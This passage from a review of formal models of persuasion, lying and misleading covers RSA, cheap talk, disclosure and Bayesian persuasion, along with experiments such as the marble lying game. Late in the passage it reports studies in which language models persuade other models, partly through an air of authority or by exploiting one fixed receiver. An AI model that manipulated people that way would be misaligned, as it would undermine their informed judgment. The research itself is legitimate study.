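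Probability words give a speaker even more freedom to persuade without clearly lying. Suppose a colleague asks whether you are coming to a meeting that you intend to miss. If you say "no", you may be asked why, and if you say "yes", you will break your word, but "I might" avoids both problems. *A Computational Pragmatics for Weaseling* (Vignero, 2019) models a speaker who divides weight between informing the listener and serving her own interests. Words like "probably" fit different probabilities to different degrees, so the speaker can stretch them without saying anything clearly false.

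She gains something different from what a contestant gains with a long stick. She may not care whether her colleague believes she will come, as long as nobody can hold her to an answer. The β term measures belief, so it would leave out this gain. Vignero's self-interested term could include it, but the talk doesn't specify what that term contains, so the model makes no definite predictions yet.

### Four good reasons for ordering takeaway

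Strong evidence can make a listener suspicious, although in the cases so far it has always helped the persuader. If a friend texts that she has ordered takeaway and adds four excellent reasons, and you had no objection to takeaway, you may wonder why she thought you would. *The lady doth protest too much!*, by Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues, models this suspicion with RSA.

Their speaker wants the listener to believe that an action was justified, meaning that its value v is at least some threshold θ. She can give her reasons or leave them out, and her utility is

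U(u) = log P(listener believes v ≥ θ after u) − C(u)

This goal combines persuasion with a penalty for effort and has no separate term for informing the listener. Giving reasons has little effect on a listener who already agrees, so it is rarely worth the effort, but it has much more effect on one who disagrees.

A simplified version with two kinds of listener, equally likely at first, shows the size of the effect. One values the action at about 5 and the other at about −1, each give or take 2. In the researchers' simulations, the threshold is 3, α is 1, giving reasons lowers the speaker's utility by 1.5, and good reasons raise an opinion held this firmly by 2 points. The speaker then gives reasons 21% of the time if she expects to meet the first listener and 61% if she expects the second. Someone who hears her reasons should therefore think it 75% likely that she expected disagreement.

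Even if the speaker seems to have expected the listener to disapprove of the action, it doesn't follow that he should now think worse of it, since he knows his own earlier opinion. Pulapura and colleagues therefore add a weight, λ, so that the listener updates partly from that opinion and partly from the one she seems to have attributed to him, because her defensiveness may point to objections he has overlooked. Her reasons help as usual when λ = 0, but in their simulation with λ = 1, the reasons leave him less favourable than if she had said nothing. The prediction that good reasons can backfire depends on λ, which has no equivalent in standard RSA.

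In the experiment, 60 people read text-message exchanges in which one character mentioned an action and gave either four reasons for it or none. Some actions were minor, such as ordering takeaway, and some were major, such as moving to a new flat. The researchers made sure the reasons were good, so that the weak evidence effect alone would not explain any suspicion. Participants rated how favourably the speaker had expected the other character to feel, and how favourably that character would feel now.

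For minor actions, giving reasons roughly halved the odds of a higher rating on the first question, so people inferred that the speaker had expected resistance. Reasons had no such effect for major actions. On the second question, reasons improved opinions of major actions, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by about 2.5, but made no credible difference for minor ones.

Reasons never credibly lowered the final opinion, so Pulapura and colleagues say they can't rule out the ordinary Bayesian account, in which good reasons never do harm. They suggest that suspicion and evidence may have cancelled out for minor actions. Four reasons may also have added little to what people already accepted about takeaway. The researchers also note that participants may have had too little information to judge an action from a bare message, which would have made silence look worse than it does between friends.

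There is also some doubt about why the suspicion vanished for major actions. The model's explanation is that a major decision has a higher threshold, so it needs defending even to a sympathetic listener. But in the example with two listeners, raising the threshold from 3 to 7 lowers the inferred chance of expected disagreement only from 75% to 69%. The scenarios also differed in that speakers volunteered their reasons for minor actions but gave them for major ones after the other character had probed. Answering a question needs no special explanation, so the probing may have removed the suspicion by itself.

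### Too little evidence and too much

It can count against a speaker when she gives too little, as in a weak argument, or too much, as in a long justification. The two models behind these conclusions rest on different assumptions about what the speaker could have done and what the listener doesn't know.

| | Stick Contest | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Can she say nothing? | No | Yes, at no cost |
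| Does better evidence cost more? | No | Yes |
| What must the listener work out? | What other evidence she has | What she expected him to think |
| What makes him suspicious? | Weaker evidence than he expected | More evidence than he expected |

If long sticks were a nuisance to lift, a contestant might show a 6-inch one to save effort. If the extra effort exactly offset the persuasive advantage of longer sticks, she would choose at random, and the judge should then believe "longer" at 58%, as if she had no goal. With the text-message speaker, by contrast, removing the effort weakens the listener's inference. If giving reasons took her no effort, a listener who heard them should think it 62% likely that she expected disagreement, instead of 75%. If she also always takes the better option, she gives reasons to everyone and the listener learns nothing about what she expected.

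The speaker's goal matters as much as her costs. Two participants thought some speakers were "virtue-signaling", giving reasons in order to look conscientious. Such a speaker might justify her takeaway even to someone she knew would approve, so her reasons would be poor evidence that she had expected an argument. Similarly, a contestant who wants to look unbiased may hold back her longest stick, and the judge would be wrong to conclude that she has no long stick.

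In ordinary arguments, listeners are often unsure both how good the speaker's evidence is and how much resistance she expected. A single weak reason might then suggest that she had no better ones, while four good reasons might suggest that she was worried about resistance. If so, the most persuasive number of reasons would be in between. Pulapura and colleagues propose testing this by varying the length of the argument, since their own speakers gave either four reasons or none.

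## Speakers who lie and can be caught

The buyer in the earlier examples can doubt the seller, but he can't have the units retested and penalize her if she lied. Only her own utility could stop her from lying, through either a wish to inform him or a fixed penalty κ for saying something she believed false. In real dealings, fear of getting caught is much of what stops people from lying, and a liar has to consider which lies the listener would challenge. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) models a speaker who does this and a listener who considers when she would lie.

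### Ten marbles and a challenge

In their game, the speaker and listener both see a box of red and blue marbles. The speaker draws ten at random, out of the listener's sight, and reports how many are red. If he accepts her report, she scores a point for each red marble reported and he scores a point for each blue one. If he challenges a lie, she loses 5 points and he gains 5. If he challenges a true report, she scores as usual and he takes a 5-point penalty. The table shows both scores, hers first, when she has drawn four red marbles.

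| She reports | He accepts | He challenges |
|---|---|---|
| "Four" (true) | 4 and 6 | 4 and 1 |
| "Seven" (false) | 7 and 3 | −5 and 5 |
| "Ten" (false) | 10 and 0 | −5 and 5 |

Oey and colleagues told players to win by as many points as possible, so the gap between the scores is what matters. If he always accepts "four", telling the truth leaves her 2 points behind. "Seven" puts her 4 points ahead if he accepts it and 10 behind if he challenges it, so it is better than the truth if he challenges it less than 43% of the time. "Ten" puts her further ahead if he accepts it, but he is more likely to challenge it. If he challenges "seven" 30% of the time and "ten" 80% of the time, she ends up an average of 0.2 points behind with "seven" and 6 points behind with "ten", so "seven" is the best of the three reports.

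The listener can make a similar calculation. Accepting "seven" leaves him 4 points behind. Challenging it puts him 10 ahead if it is a lie and 9 behind if it is true, so he should challenge if he thinks the chance of a lie is above 26%. Suppose the speaker says "seven" one time in ten when he has fewer than seven red marbles, always when he has exactly seven, and never when he has more. The listener's best response then depends on the box.

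| Red marbles in the box | Chance that "seven" is a lie | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | Challenge |
| 50% | 41% | Challenge |
| 80% | 6% | Accept |

"One time in ten" was only an assumption, and how often she really lies depends on how often she expects him to challenge. The model therefore has two linked equations, one for the value V that each player expects from each choice:

V_listener(r | u) ∝ Σ U_listener(r, u, w) × P_speaker(u | w) × P(w)

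V_speaker(u | w) ∝ Σ U_speaker(r, u, w) × P_listener(r | u)

Here w is the true number of red marbles, u is the number she reports, and r is his response (accept or challenge). The first sum is over the numbers she might have drawn and the second is over his responses. Both players then choose using a softmax.

Unlike in RSA, the listener has payoffs and a move of his own, and both players face penalties. The speaker's utility has no informational term. It is just the score she expects from her report, so a false report is possible without a small truth value ε. Her only reason to tell the truth is that lying may lower that score.

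The model also needs a new way to end the recursion, because players with opposed aims can keep changing their strategies in response to each other without settling. Oey and colleagues use the cognitive hierarchy model from game theory, in which each player assumes that the number of steps ahead opponents reason follows a Poisson distribution. A listener at step 0 challenges at random, one at step 1 responds to a speaker who expects random challenges, and so on. Earlier research found that an average of 1.5 steps describes people well in other games. With that average, about 22% of opponents take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and the rest take more. The player chooses the best response to this mixture. Modellers usually tune the average to match people's behaviour, without checking separately how far ahead real opponents reason.

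### Redder boxes, bigger lies

In the first experiment, 212 students each played 100 rounds, alternating between speaker and listener. They believed they were playing another person, but the opponent was a computer. The marbles in the box were 20%, 50% or 80% red, and the speaker scored for red marbles in one version and for blue in the other. After the practice rounds, players saw only running totals, so they had little chance to learn how the computer played.

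People lied more when the truth was worse for them. Each extra red marble a speaker had drawn lowered the odds of a lie by about 24% when red marbles earned points, and raised them by about 16% when blue marbles did. The content of the lies also depended on the box. The table gives the average lie from speakers who had drawn five red marbles, and the report that listeners were most willing to accept.

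| Red marbles in the box | Average lie, speaker scores for red | Average lie, speaker scores for blue | Most accepted report, speaker scores for red | Most accepted report, speaker scores for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

Oey and colleagues compared their recursive model with three simpler accounts of lying. In one, everyone dislikes big lies and exaggerates the truth by a small amount. In another, some people always tell the truth and the rest exaggerate a little. Neither account depends on the payoffs or the box, so neither predicts the changes in how often people lied or what they said. In the third, the speaker lacks theory of mind, meaning that she doesn't reason about the listener's beliefs or aims. She wants points but thinks he challenges at random. Since that would make every claim equally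 risky, her best lie is "ten" whatever is in the box. Only the recursive model predicts bigger lies when the box is redder.

Listeners also thought about motives. In *Designing good deception*, Oey, Schachner and Vul had tested 193 students on an earlier version of the game, with a half-red box and points for red. The students challenged reports more often as the reported number rose, which makes sense because nobody who scores for red would falsely report "one". If they had considered only whether a report was statistically unusual, they would have challenged "one" as readily as "nine".

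Some of the numbers in the table fit the recursive model less well. When red scored and the box was 20% red, speakers who had drawn five red marbles told "lies" that averaged 4.8, below the true number. Reporting too few can't help such a speaker, because a true report scores her more points and she keeps them even if the listener challenges it. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, so some were probably slips or random choices. People also responded only weakly to the share of red marbles in the box. The expected number of red marbles rises from two to eight between the first row and the last, but the average lie and the most accepted report each rose by only about two. The experiment supports the model's predictions about the direction of each effect better than its exact numbers.

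### Lies for an audience that sees less

Both players saw the same box in the first experiment, so the results couldn't distinguish a speaker who considered what the listener would believe from one who told whatever lie seemed reasonable to her. The second experiment, with 258 students, gave the players different views. The listener saw only the marbles behind a small window, while the speaker saw those and the rest of the box. Sometimes the whole box was 20% red but the marbles in the window were 80% red. Fewer than one in a thousand draws from that box would contain seven or more red marbles, but a listener who assumed the window was representative would expect that many in 88% of draws.

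Speakers took advantage of this. The marbles in the window explained about 12% of the variation in their lies, compared with only 0.3% for the marbles in the whole box. The odds of a lie were about 40% higher when the window was 80% red than when it was half red, and about 20% lower when it was 20% red. *Lies are crafted to the audience* (Oey and Vul, 2021) reports that speakers lied 40% of the time overall in this experiment.

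Neither of the earlier ways to model a liar would produce this result. A fixed κ penalizes "seven" equally whoever is listening. With strict meanings, RSA's literal listener believes "seven" whatever he has seen in the window, so a speaker who predicts him has no reason to adjust her lie. She has to predict a listener who compares her claim with what he already believes and can act on a mismatch.

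Speakers saw the listener's side imperfectly, since their answers about what he would think was in the box partly reflected marbles only they could see. The game may have made them better at this than they usually are, because they had played the listener in the previous round. Playing both roles also seemed to help people in the teaching experiments. Oey and colleagues conclude that people reason at least two levels deep in this game, but their data don't establish an upper limit. The results are averages over many players, so they don't show that each player reasoned this way.

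### What the surveyor might have seen

Liars often don't know what their audience knows. If you forgot to buy your partner's favourite soda, you could say the shop had run out, but your partner may have been there this morning. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke studied this problem in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production* by having 100 people play the head of an oil company that wants to build a pipeline through a park. The company can build only if the reports list fewer than two bear dens in total. A government surveyor inspects one third of the park alone, the company inspects another third alone, and they inspect the remaining third together. The company then reports how many dens it found in its own third. If the surveyor doubts the report, an investigation reveals the truth, and a company caught lying loses.

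Bears sometimes leave tracks, which can be anywhere in the park and prove that it contains at least one den. Suppose the shared third has a track but no den, and the company has found one den in its own third. If the surveyor's third is empty, the company wins by reporting "one", while "zero" would be an obvious lie because the track proves that there is a den. If the surveyor has found one den, "one" brings the total to two and loses, while "zero" is believable and could win. So the company's best report depends on what is in the surveyor's third, which the company has never seen.

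Tan and colleagues' main model estimates what the surveyor might have found and averages over the possibilities. Its predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.90, compared with 0.87 for a model that uses only the knowledge both sides share. The difference is small, but the main model fit 80 of the 100 individuals better. The shared-knowledge model failed in cases like the example, where people were willing to risk saying "zero".

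The main model also includes a fixed penalty for lying, which plays the same role as κ. Removing this penalty lowered the correlation to 0.80. Its best-fitting value was 0.34, so a lie had to raise the chance of winning by 34 percentage points before people preferred it to the truth. In six scenarios the company had already lost because the shared third contained two dens. Most people then told the truth, although lying could no longer hurt them. Those who did lie showed no preference for small lies over big ones, which suggests that the penalty applies to lies of any size. It could reflect a moral objection to lying, or just the effort of working out whether a lie is worthwhile.

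People departed from the model in one respect. The model predicts more reports of "zero" as tracks accumulate, because more tracks make it likelier that the surveyor has found a den too. People lied fairly consistently, but they did not report "zero" more often when there were more tracks. The surveyor knows what is in the surveyor's third, so people may also have been thinking only about where the bears were, and not about what the surveyor believed. Tan and colleagues suggest testing this with a surveyor who sees double and counts every den twice.

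### Misleading is safer, but gives something away

A listener who checks the facts can catch a lie but not a misleading truth. But a misleading truth contains real information, which a suspicious listener can use. In the pirate game, where hints had to be true, Ransom and colleagues varied how much information the misleading hint contained. It always pointed towards a wrong treasure map, but it ruled out none, one or two of the four maps. The more maps it ruled out, the more people preferred an uninformative hint.

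They were worse at working out how suspicious the hunter would be. In the first of two experiments, 120 students learned that the hint would come from a random member of a crew of six, and that the hunter knew how many of the six were deceivers. Raising that number from one to five did not significantly change the hints they chose. People reacted to the hunter's suspicion only in the second experiment, when the researchers told them directly whom the hunter expected the hint to come from. Working out the hunter's suspicion from the makeup of the crew is harder than the inference in the marble game, where people could see the listener's view of the box.

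Averages may also hide differences between two kinds of people. In *Where the truth lies*, Navarro, Ransom and colleagues (2019) had people play deceivers and targets in games that ruled out lying. One group inferred the other person's intentions from the context and the message. These people misled others more often as senders and were easier to mislead as receivers. The other group was equally cautious in every situation, so a single weight fitted to both groups would describe neither well.

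Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous (2019), in *Strategies of Deception*, compared lies with misleading sentences in a card game with 103 participants. The speaker completes the sentence "The green card is the card where …", and the listener has to pick the green-bordered card from two whose borders he can't see. In the competitive versions, she wins if he picks the other one. In some rounds she can describe the wrong card only by lying, for instance by saying that all the objects are rockets, while in others she can mislead him with a true sentence. If every object on the green card is a key, "some of the objects are keys" is true of it but suggests the other card, where only some are. In every round she can also choose a description that doesn't help him.

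The listener was again a computer posing as a person. It either took the speaker's descriptions at face value or always chose the opposite card, and the speaker could work out which from 18 practice rounds. Of the 64 people in the competitive versions, only 38 chose the best description in at least half of those rounds. The rest showed no clear strategy, although some may have been varying their answers to be unpredictable.

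Participants who had learned the listener's habits used implicatures to mislead him, even though both sides knew they were opponents. This fits Berstler's account of how hearers interpret speakers they don't trust. However, people misled less consistently with "some" than they lied. With number words, as in "five of the objects are blue" when more are, they misled as consistently as they lied. Franke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged misleading numbers to be lies but were undecided about "some". The line between lying and misleading, which determines whether κ applies, may therefore depend on the word used.

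The winning strategy against the listener who reversed everything was a double bluff, which meant describing the green card truthfully. This takes one more step of reasoning than simple deception, yet people managed it slightly more often. Franke and colleagues point out that someone who has worked out the double bluff only has to tell the truth every time, while simple deception means resisting the urge to describe the right card on every round. The Poisson mix varies only the number of reasoning steps, so it doesn't fully account for how hard a strategy is.

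No round of the card game offered both a lie and a misleading truth, so the game can't show which people prefer. Franke and colleagues describe an earlier game, by Montague and colleagues, in which the listener could check whether hints were false and adjust his trust. Speakers in that game preferred misleading hints to false ones. Students in the gambling scenario and others like it had the same preference, although nobody would have checked their answers.

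### Crumbs on the kitchen floor

People can also deceive by what they do, as when a thief leaves evidence that points to someone else. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues asked 100 people to draw a route from an agent's room to the fridge and back. Half were fetching a snack. The other half were stealing a roommate's snack and wanted to avoid suspicion, knowing that the agent would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back.

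The model is close to the one for the marble game. A suspect chooses a route by softmax, with a cost that combines two things:

cost = weight × length of route + (1 − weight) × chance of accusation

An innocent suspect takes the shortest route, and a naive detective assumes that everybody does. A thief anticipates the naive detective's reasoning and chooses a route whose crumbs might incriminate the other resident. A sophisticated detective expects the thief to do this. The model has no further levels, and each player is certain of the opponent's level instead of considering a mixture of levels.

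Thieves behaved broadly as predicted. They went straight to the fridge but took a roundabout way back, and their routes were about 2.2 steps longer than those of people with nothing to hide. The model's thieves took detours about twice as long. Teo and colleagues also compared the model's routes with people's using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, the model was closer to people than a model that chose routes at random.

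The detectives' answers are harder to explain. Another 100 people saw where the crumbs had fallen and judged which of two residents had taken the snack, on a scale running 50 points either side of "uncertain". Those who knew that the culprit was a thief covering his tracks gave answers about 10 points closer to the middle. A sophisticated detective would be less certain, but so would somebody who had no idea how thieves behave and trusted the crumbs less.

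Teo and colleagues compared several models of the detectives using AIC, a score similar to the WAIC used for the Stick Contest. Lower is better for both.

| How the detective judges | Ordinary snack | Stolen snack |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive model | 206 | 203 |
| Assumes that routes are random | 201 | 203 |
| Uses distances to the fridge and the crumbs | 207 | 185 |
| Uses the routes that people really drew | 239 | 241 |

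When the snack was stolen, a rule based on distances did much better than the recursive model, even after the penalty for its extra parameters. A detective who thought suspects wandered at random did as well as one who reasoned about their plans. Bayes' rule applied to the real suspects' routes gave the worst match. That may be partly because those routes left much of the floor unvisited, but the result is no evidence that detectives knew what thieves actually do.

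So people planned deception much as the recursive model predicts, but it is unclear whether they used the same reasoning to detect someone else's. This may be because the sophisticated detective has to think one step further than the thief, or because the resident nearest the crumbs was often a reasonable guess in these apartments. Teo and colleagues propose rearranging the rooms so that this shortcut no longer works, and increasing the penalty for accusing the wrong person.

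## Conflicting interests: recursion compared with game theory

Oey and colleagues had to limit how far ahead players reason in their lying game, because two people with opposed aims can keep outguessing each other indefinitely. A helpful speaker and her listener don't have this problem because, as Zaslavsky and colleagues proved, each one's step of reasoning raises the same quantity, G. G has an upper limit, so the gains eventually shrink to zero. When the speaker and listener want different things, each step can undo the gain from the last.

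A coin game in *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* is the extreme case. Alice sees how a coin has landed, and Bob guesses. He wins if he is right, and otherwise she wins. Before he guesses, she may say "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. If Bob believes her, she should lie. If he expects a lie, he should guess the opposite of what she says, so she should tell the truth. But then he should believe her, and the reasoning starts over.

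Softmax choice can damp this cycle. If a win is worth 1 and both players have the same α, the cycle dies out when α is below 2 and never stops when α is above 2. Once it dies out, Alice picks her words at random and Bob ignores them.

Game theorists usually skip the steps and look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only their own. In every equilibrium of the coin game, Bob learns nothing from Alice's words.

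### An adviser who wants a higher number

Most conflicts are less complete than this. Suppose an adviser knows a number w, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants his estimate to equal w, and the adviser wants it to equal w + b, where b is 0.1. Each loses the squared distance between his estimate and their own target, so she would still rather he had a rough idea of w than none.

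If the listener believes the adviser, she adds 0.1 to the truth. He learns to subtract 0.1, so she adds 0.2, and when he subtracts 0.2, she adds 0.3. On a scale with no upper limit, the exaggeration would keep growing, though he could correct for it each time. This scale stops at 1, and reports for the higher states reach that limit first. The table shows what happens when the adviser can report any multiple of 0.1. After each round, the listener works out the average state behind each report and takes any report she has stopped using to mean 0.

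| Round | Her report when w = 0.5 | She reports 1.0 when w is above | Number of different reports she uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 7 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 3 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Limit | 1.0 | 0.30 | 2 |

This recursion does converge, but by then the adviser has only two useful messages left. "1.0" means that w is above 0.3, and "0.9" means that it is below.

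Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in every equilibrium of a game of this kind, the speaker in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. Here the boundary between the two intervals has to be 0.3. The listener's estimates are then 0.15 and 0.65, and an adviser who knows that w is exactly 0.3 wants him to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those estimates. A third interval wouldn't fit, because each interval has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4. If b were 0.25 or more, nothing she said could inform him.

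Economists call this setting *cheap talk*, because the choice of words doesn't affect anyone's payoff directly. The words also have no fixed meaning. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, points out that you can relabel the messages in any equilibrium and get another equilibrium. The adviser could use the messages "above 0.3" and "below 0.3" and always tell the truth, or use "1.0" and "0.9" and almost always say something false, and the listener would learn the same thing. Every such game also has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which he ignores her and she has no reason to say anything informative.

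Equilibrium analysis differs from RSA mainly in that it doesn't assume that words start with any particular meaning, and it requires each side to have the other's strategy exactly right. RSA starts from a listener who takes words literally and stops after a step or two of recursion.

### People reveal more than they should

In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in the laboratory. Senders' messages were more informative than the theory's most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than it predicts. Average payoffs were still very close to the predicted ones.

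Later experiments have mostly found the same thing. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) sums up 25 years of them. As the theory predicts, people transmit less information as their interests diverge, but there is little or no sign of the intervals. Senders add something to the true number, and receivers could work out more from this than they could in equilibrium. The adviser in the first rows of the table behaves like these senders, as did the AI advisers in Hasani Balyani's experiment.

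Lafky, Lai and Lim explain why limited reasoning would have this effect. Models of limited reasoning usually start with a truthful speaker. Each further step of reasoning makes the speaker less honest, but only an unlimited number of steps would remove all honesty. A person who stops after one or two steps is therefore still quite informative.

People might also overcommunicate because they dislike lying, and an average level of exaggeration can't distinguish this from limited reasoning. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had the same participants in Taiwan play a game with five possible states and a simpler one with three. People overcommunicated in both, but they came closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. A dislike of lying should be about the same in both games, but the best strategy is easier to work out with three states. I count this as only moderate evidence for limited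 reasoning, because changing the number of states also changes which exaggerations are possible.

### Claims that a buyer can check

If the speaker can prove what she says, a conflict of interest can instead force her to reveal everything. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that in equilibrium buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

Suppose the seller with three units holds a certificate for each unit that passed. She can hide certificates but can't forge them, and she wants the buyer's estimate of the number of good units to be as high as possible. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would estimate 1.5. Sellers with two or three good units can do better by showing their certificates, so they do. The buyer then takes silence to mean zero or one good unit, an average of 0.5, so a seller with one good unit shows her certificate as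 well. Only a seller with no good units stays silent, and the buyer can infer this from her silence. Economists call this *unravelling*.

Unravelling depends on the buyer being sure that the seller has evidence to show. If half of all sellers have never had their units tested, a buyer who hears nothing estimates about 1.17 good units. Sellers with one good unit or none can then pass as untested by staying silent. The seller must also be able to prove exactly how good her product is. If she could say only "none", "some" or "all", she could not distinguish two good units from one. Similarly, nobody in the Stick Contest could show all five sticks.

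RSA with strict meanings also rules out false statements. The difference is that the seller here has no wish to inform anyone, and the buyer has to follow the argument to its end. Sobel's definitions also connect disclosure with cheap talk. In his disclosure game, the penalty for a false statement is so large that the sender never makes one. This penalty is the fixed cost of lying, κ. Setting κ to zero gives cheap talk, and setting it very high gives verifiable disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theoretical work has taken one of these two approaches. Most real speakers presumably fall between them.

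The argument can fail if the listener has to settle on a single interpretation instead of an average. In a second game from *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict*, a speaker of high or low quality wants the hearer to conclude that she is of high quality. If most speakers are of high quality, he will conclude that she is too, even when she says something vague. High-quality speakers then have no reason to be specific, and low-quality speakers can pass as high-quality by using the same vague words. The paper restores unravelling by adding a small chance that the hearer is tired or distracted, takes the vague words literally and picks one of the possibilities at random. A high-quality speaker now prefers to be specific, because vague words might lead him to the wrong conclusion. RSA's literal listener, which Degen called a dummy component, therefore affects what speakers choose to say in this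 game.

### Choosing how to report before knowing the facts

The biased adviser would benefit from being honest. Her average loss is 0.041 in the equilibrium with two messages, but it would be only 0.01 if the listener always knew w exactly. She can't achieve this lower loss by promising to tell the truth, because once the listener believed her, she would want to add 0.1 to the value she reported.

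Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow asked in 2011 what a speaker could achieve if such promises were binding. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) sets out their model of *Bayesian persuasion* step by step. The speaker first commits publicly to a reporting rule that sets how likely she is to send each message in each state. The state arises only after this commitment, and the rule then produces a message. The listener knows the reporting rule and applies Bayes' rule to what he hears.

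Their best-known example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, so the judge would convict nobody without evidence and 30% after a perfect investigation. The prosecutor instead commits to an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. These two groups each make up 30% of all defendants, so an incriminated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants.

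The prosecutor doesn't fool the judge, whose belief in guilt still averages 30%. In the same way, the beliefs of a buyer who knows a persuader's weights must average out to what he started with. But the prosecutor has arranged the evidence so that the judge's belief is either zero or just high enough to convict. The evidence leaves the judge no better off, because he now convicts an innocent defendant in 30% of cases, whereas without it he would have freed a guilty one in 30%.

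The two models differ in that an RSA speaker chooses her words after she learns the state. If the prosecutor could do the same, she would report guilt every time, and the judge would ignore her.

A weaker form of commitment can sometimes do just as well. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies speakers whose official report is only sometimes independent and otherwise contains whatever the speaker wants. If the investigation follows its rule at least four times in seven, the prosecutor can adjust the rule to allow for the interference and still get her 60% conviction rate. Below that threshold, too many innocent people would appear guilty under any rule, and the judge would convict nobody.

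The listener can also set a rule. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, he decides in advance which statements he will find persuasive, to make as few mistakes as possible. He would still want to follow the best rule after hearing the speaker, so he doesn't need to bind himself to it.

Frechette (2017) varied both verifiability and commitment in an experiment. As the theory predicts, the power to commit made communication less informative when senders couldn't lie and more informative when they could. Commitment lets senders who can't lie hide things that unravelling would otherwise expose, and it gives senders who can lie some credibility. But people conveyed more information than predicted when it was verifiable, and less when it wasn't.

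### Persuasion without a binding promise

Ordinary speakers rarely commit to a reporting rule. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without that commitment by having language models describe their own honesty in the message. A car dealer might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance she is lying about it. If that is accurate and half of all cars are bad, hearing "this car is good" raises the buyer's belief that the car is good from 50% to 56%.

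When the persuading model (DeepSeek-V3.1) was given the odds and payoffs, messages that included the calculation succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a simple appeal. The listeners were also language models.

I doubt that this replaces commitment. A dealer who always lies about bad cars can quote the same 80%, and has every reason to, so a careful buyer should keep their estimate at 50%. One of He and colleagues' own tests suggests that something besides Bayesian reasoning made the messages persuasive. Against a listener that knew about Bayesian persuasion, messages succeeded 80% of the time with correct calculations, 56% with wrong ones, and 75% with calculations that had no bearing on the decision. He and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to an air of authority. One of the 25 AI researchers who compared the messages was reminded of a teacher working through a problem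 on the blackboard.

Cheng and You's experiments with language models also lack a binding rule, since their sender learns the true state before writing. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to persuade another model, and it improved a great deal. But the receiver didn't change during training, so the sender was learning the best reply to one particular listener, like the adviser who adds 0.1 to a report that a trusting listener will believe. A receiver that was also learning might have started to discount the sender's messages.

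### Implicature between opponents

Linguists have a different reason to care about conflict, because opponents draw implicatures too, as Berstler's journalist did from a mogul she didn't trust.

In one example from *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict*, a hiring committee asks a candidate whether he speaks Portuguese, and he replies, "My wife does." Against his wishes, the committee concludes that he doesn't. This is another case of unravelling, because he would have said "yes" if he could. The committee concludes nothing about whether his children speak it, since he has no particular reason to mention them. In another example, someone asks when you will be back and you answer, "When I'm ready," which makes it clear that you won't tell them.

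Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, discuss a real case much like the mogul's. Samuel Bronston, the president of a film company, gave the same kind of reply when asked under oath about Swiss bank accounts, and he too had previously had a personal account. A court convicted him of perjury, but the US Supreme Court reversed the verdict, ruling that the lawyer should have pressed him for a clear answer.

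Asher and Lascarides, like Berstler, hold that such a reply conveys "no" even to a hearer who knows that answer is false, since otherwise it would be no more of an answer than "I'm six feet tall." On their account, hostile conversations differ from cooperative ones in how *safe* the implicatures are. An implicature is safe if the hearer can reliably treat it as part of the public record. Bronston's wasn't, because he could defensibly deny committing himself to it.

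Limited recursion can describe both the implicature and the suspicion. In one example, Michael has eaten all of Robert's cookies but admits only to eating "some". At the lowest level, Robert takes this literally and thinks Michael may have eaten them all. At the next level, Robert infers "not all". One level up, Michael expects that inference and says "some" to mislead him. At the level above that, Robert sees through this and again thinks Michael may have eaten them all. Further levels change nothing, because it would never suit Michael to confess to eating them all. Robert can see through the trick only after working out the implicature that Michael is exploiting.

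Equilibrium analysis alone has trouble with this kind of example, because equilibria don't depend on what words literally mean. Suppose Alice and Bob's coin game sometimes gives way to "share time", when both win if Bob guesses that it is share time and both lose if he doesn't. Bob should clearly believe Alice when she says "share time", and ignore "heads" and "tails". But there is an equally good equilibrium in which "heads" means share time. A small penalty for lying leaves this odd equilibrium in place, and a penalty large enough to remove it would also stop Alice from lying about the coin. Reasoning that starts from literal meaning leads directly to the sensible result.

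People's behaviour also favours a recursion with a natural starting point, at least in simple games. In a well-known experiment, one player hid a prize behind one of four doors labelled A, B, A and A, and another player looked for it. In equilibrium, both players choose each door with 25% probability, but 40% of hiders and 45% of seekers chose the third door. Seekers would therefore find the prize nearly a third of the time. The usual explanation is that the B and the two end doors stand out, and people start from these and reason a step or two further. The paper suggests that literal meaning stands out in the same way in language. The cheap-talk experiments are more direct evidence for the same conclusion, because they involve messages rather than doors.

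### Witnesses and kings

Real arguments are harder to model than any of these games. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) uses 3,325 questions and answers from cross-examinations in three American trials, including O. J. Simpson's. In one exchange, a prosecutor asks an expert witness how many states and courts have refused to accept him as an expert. He replies that no state has, and admits only when pressed that one court rejected a line of his testimony.

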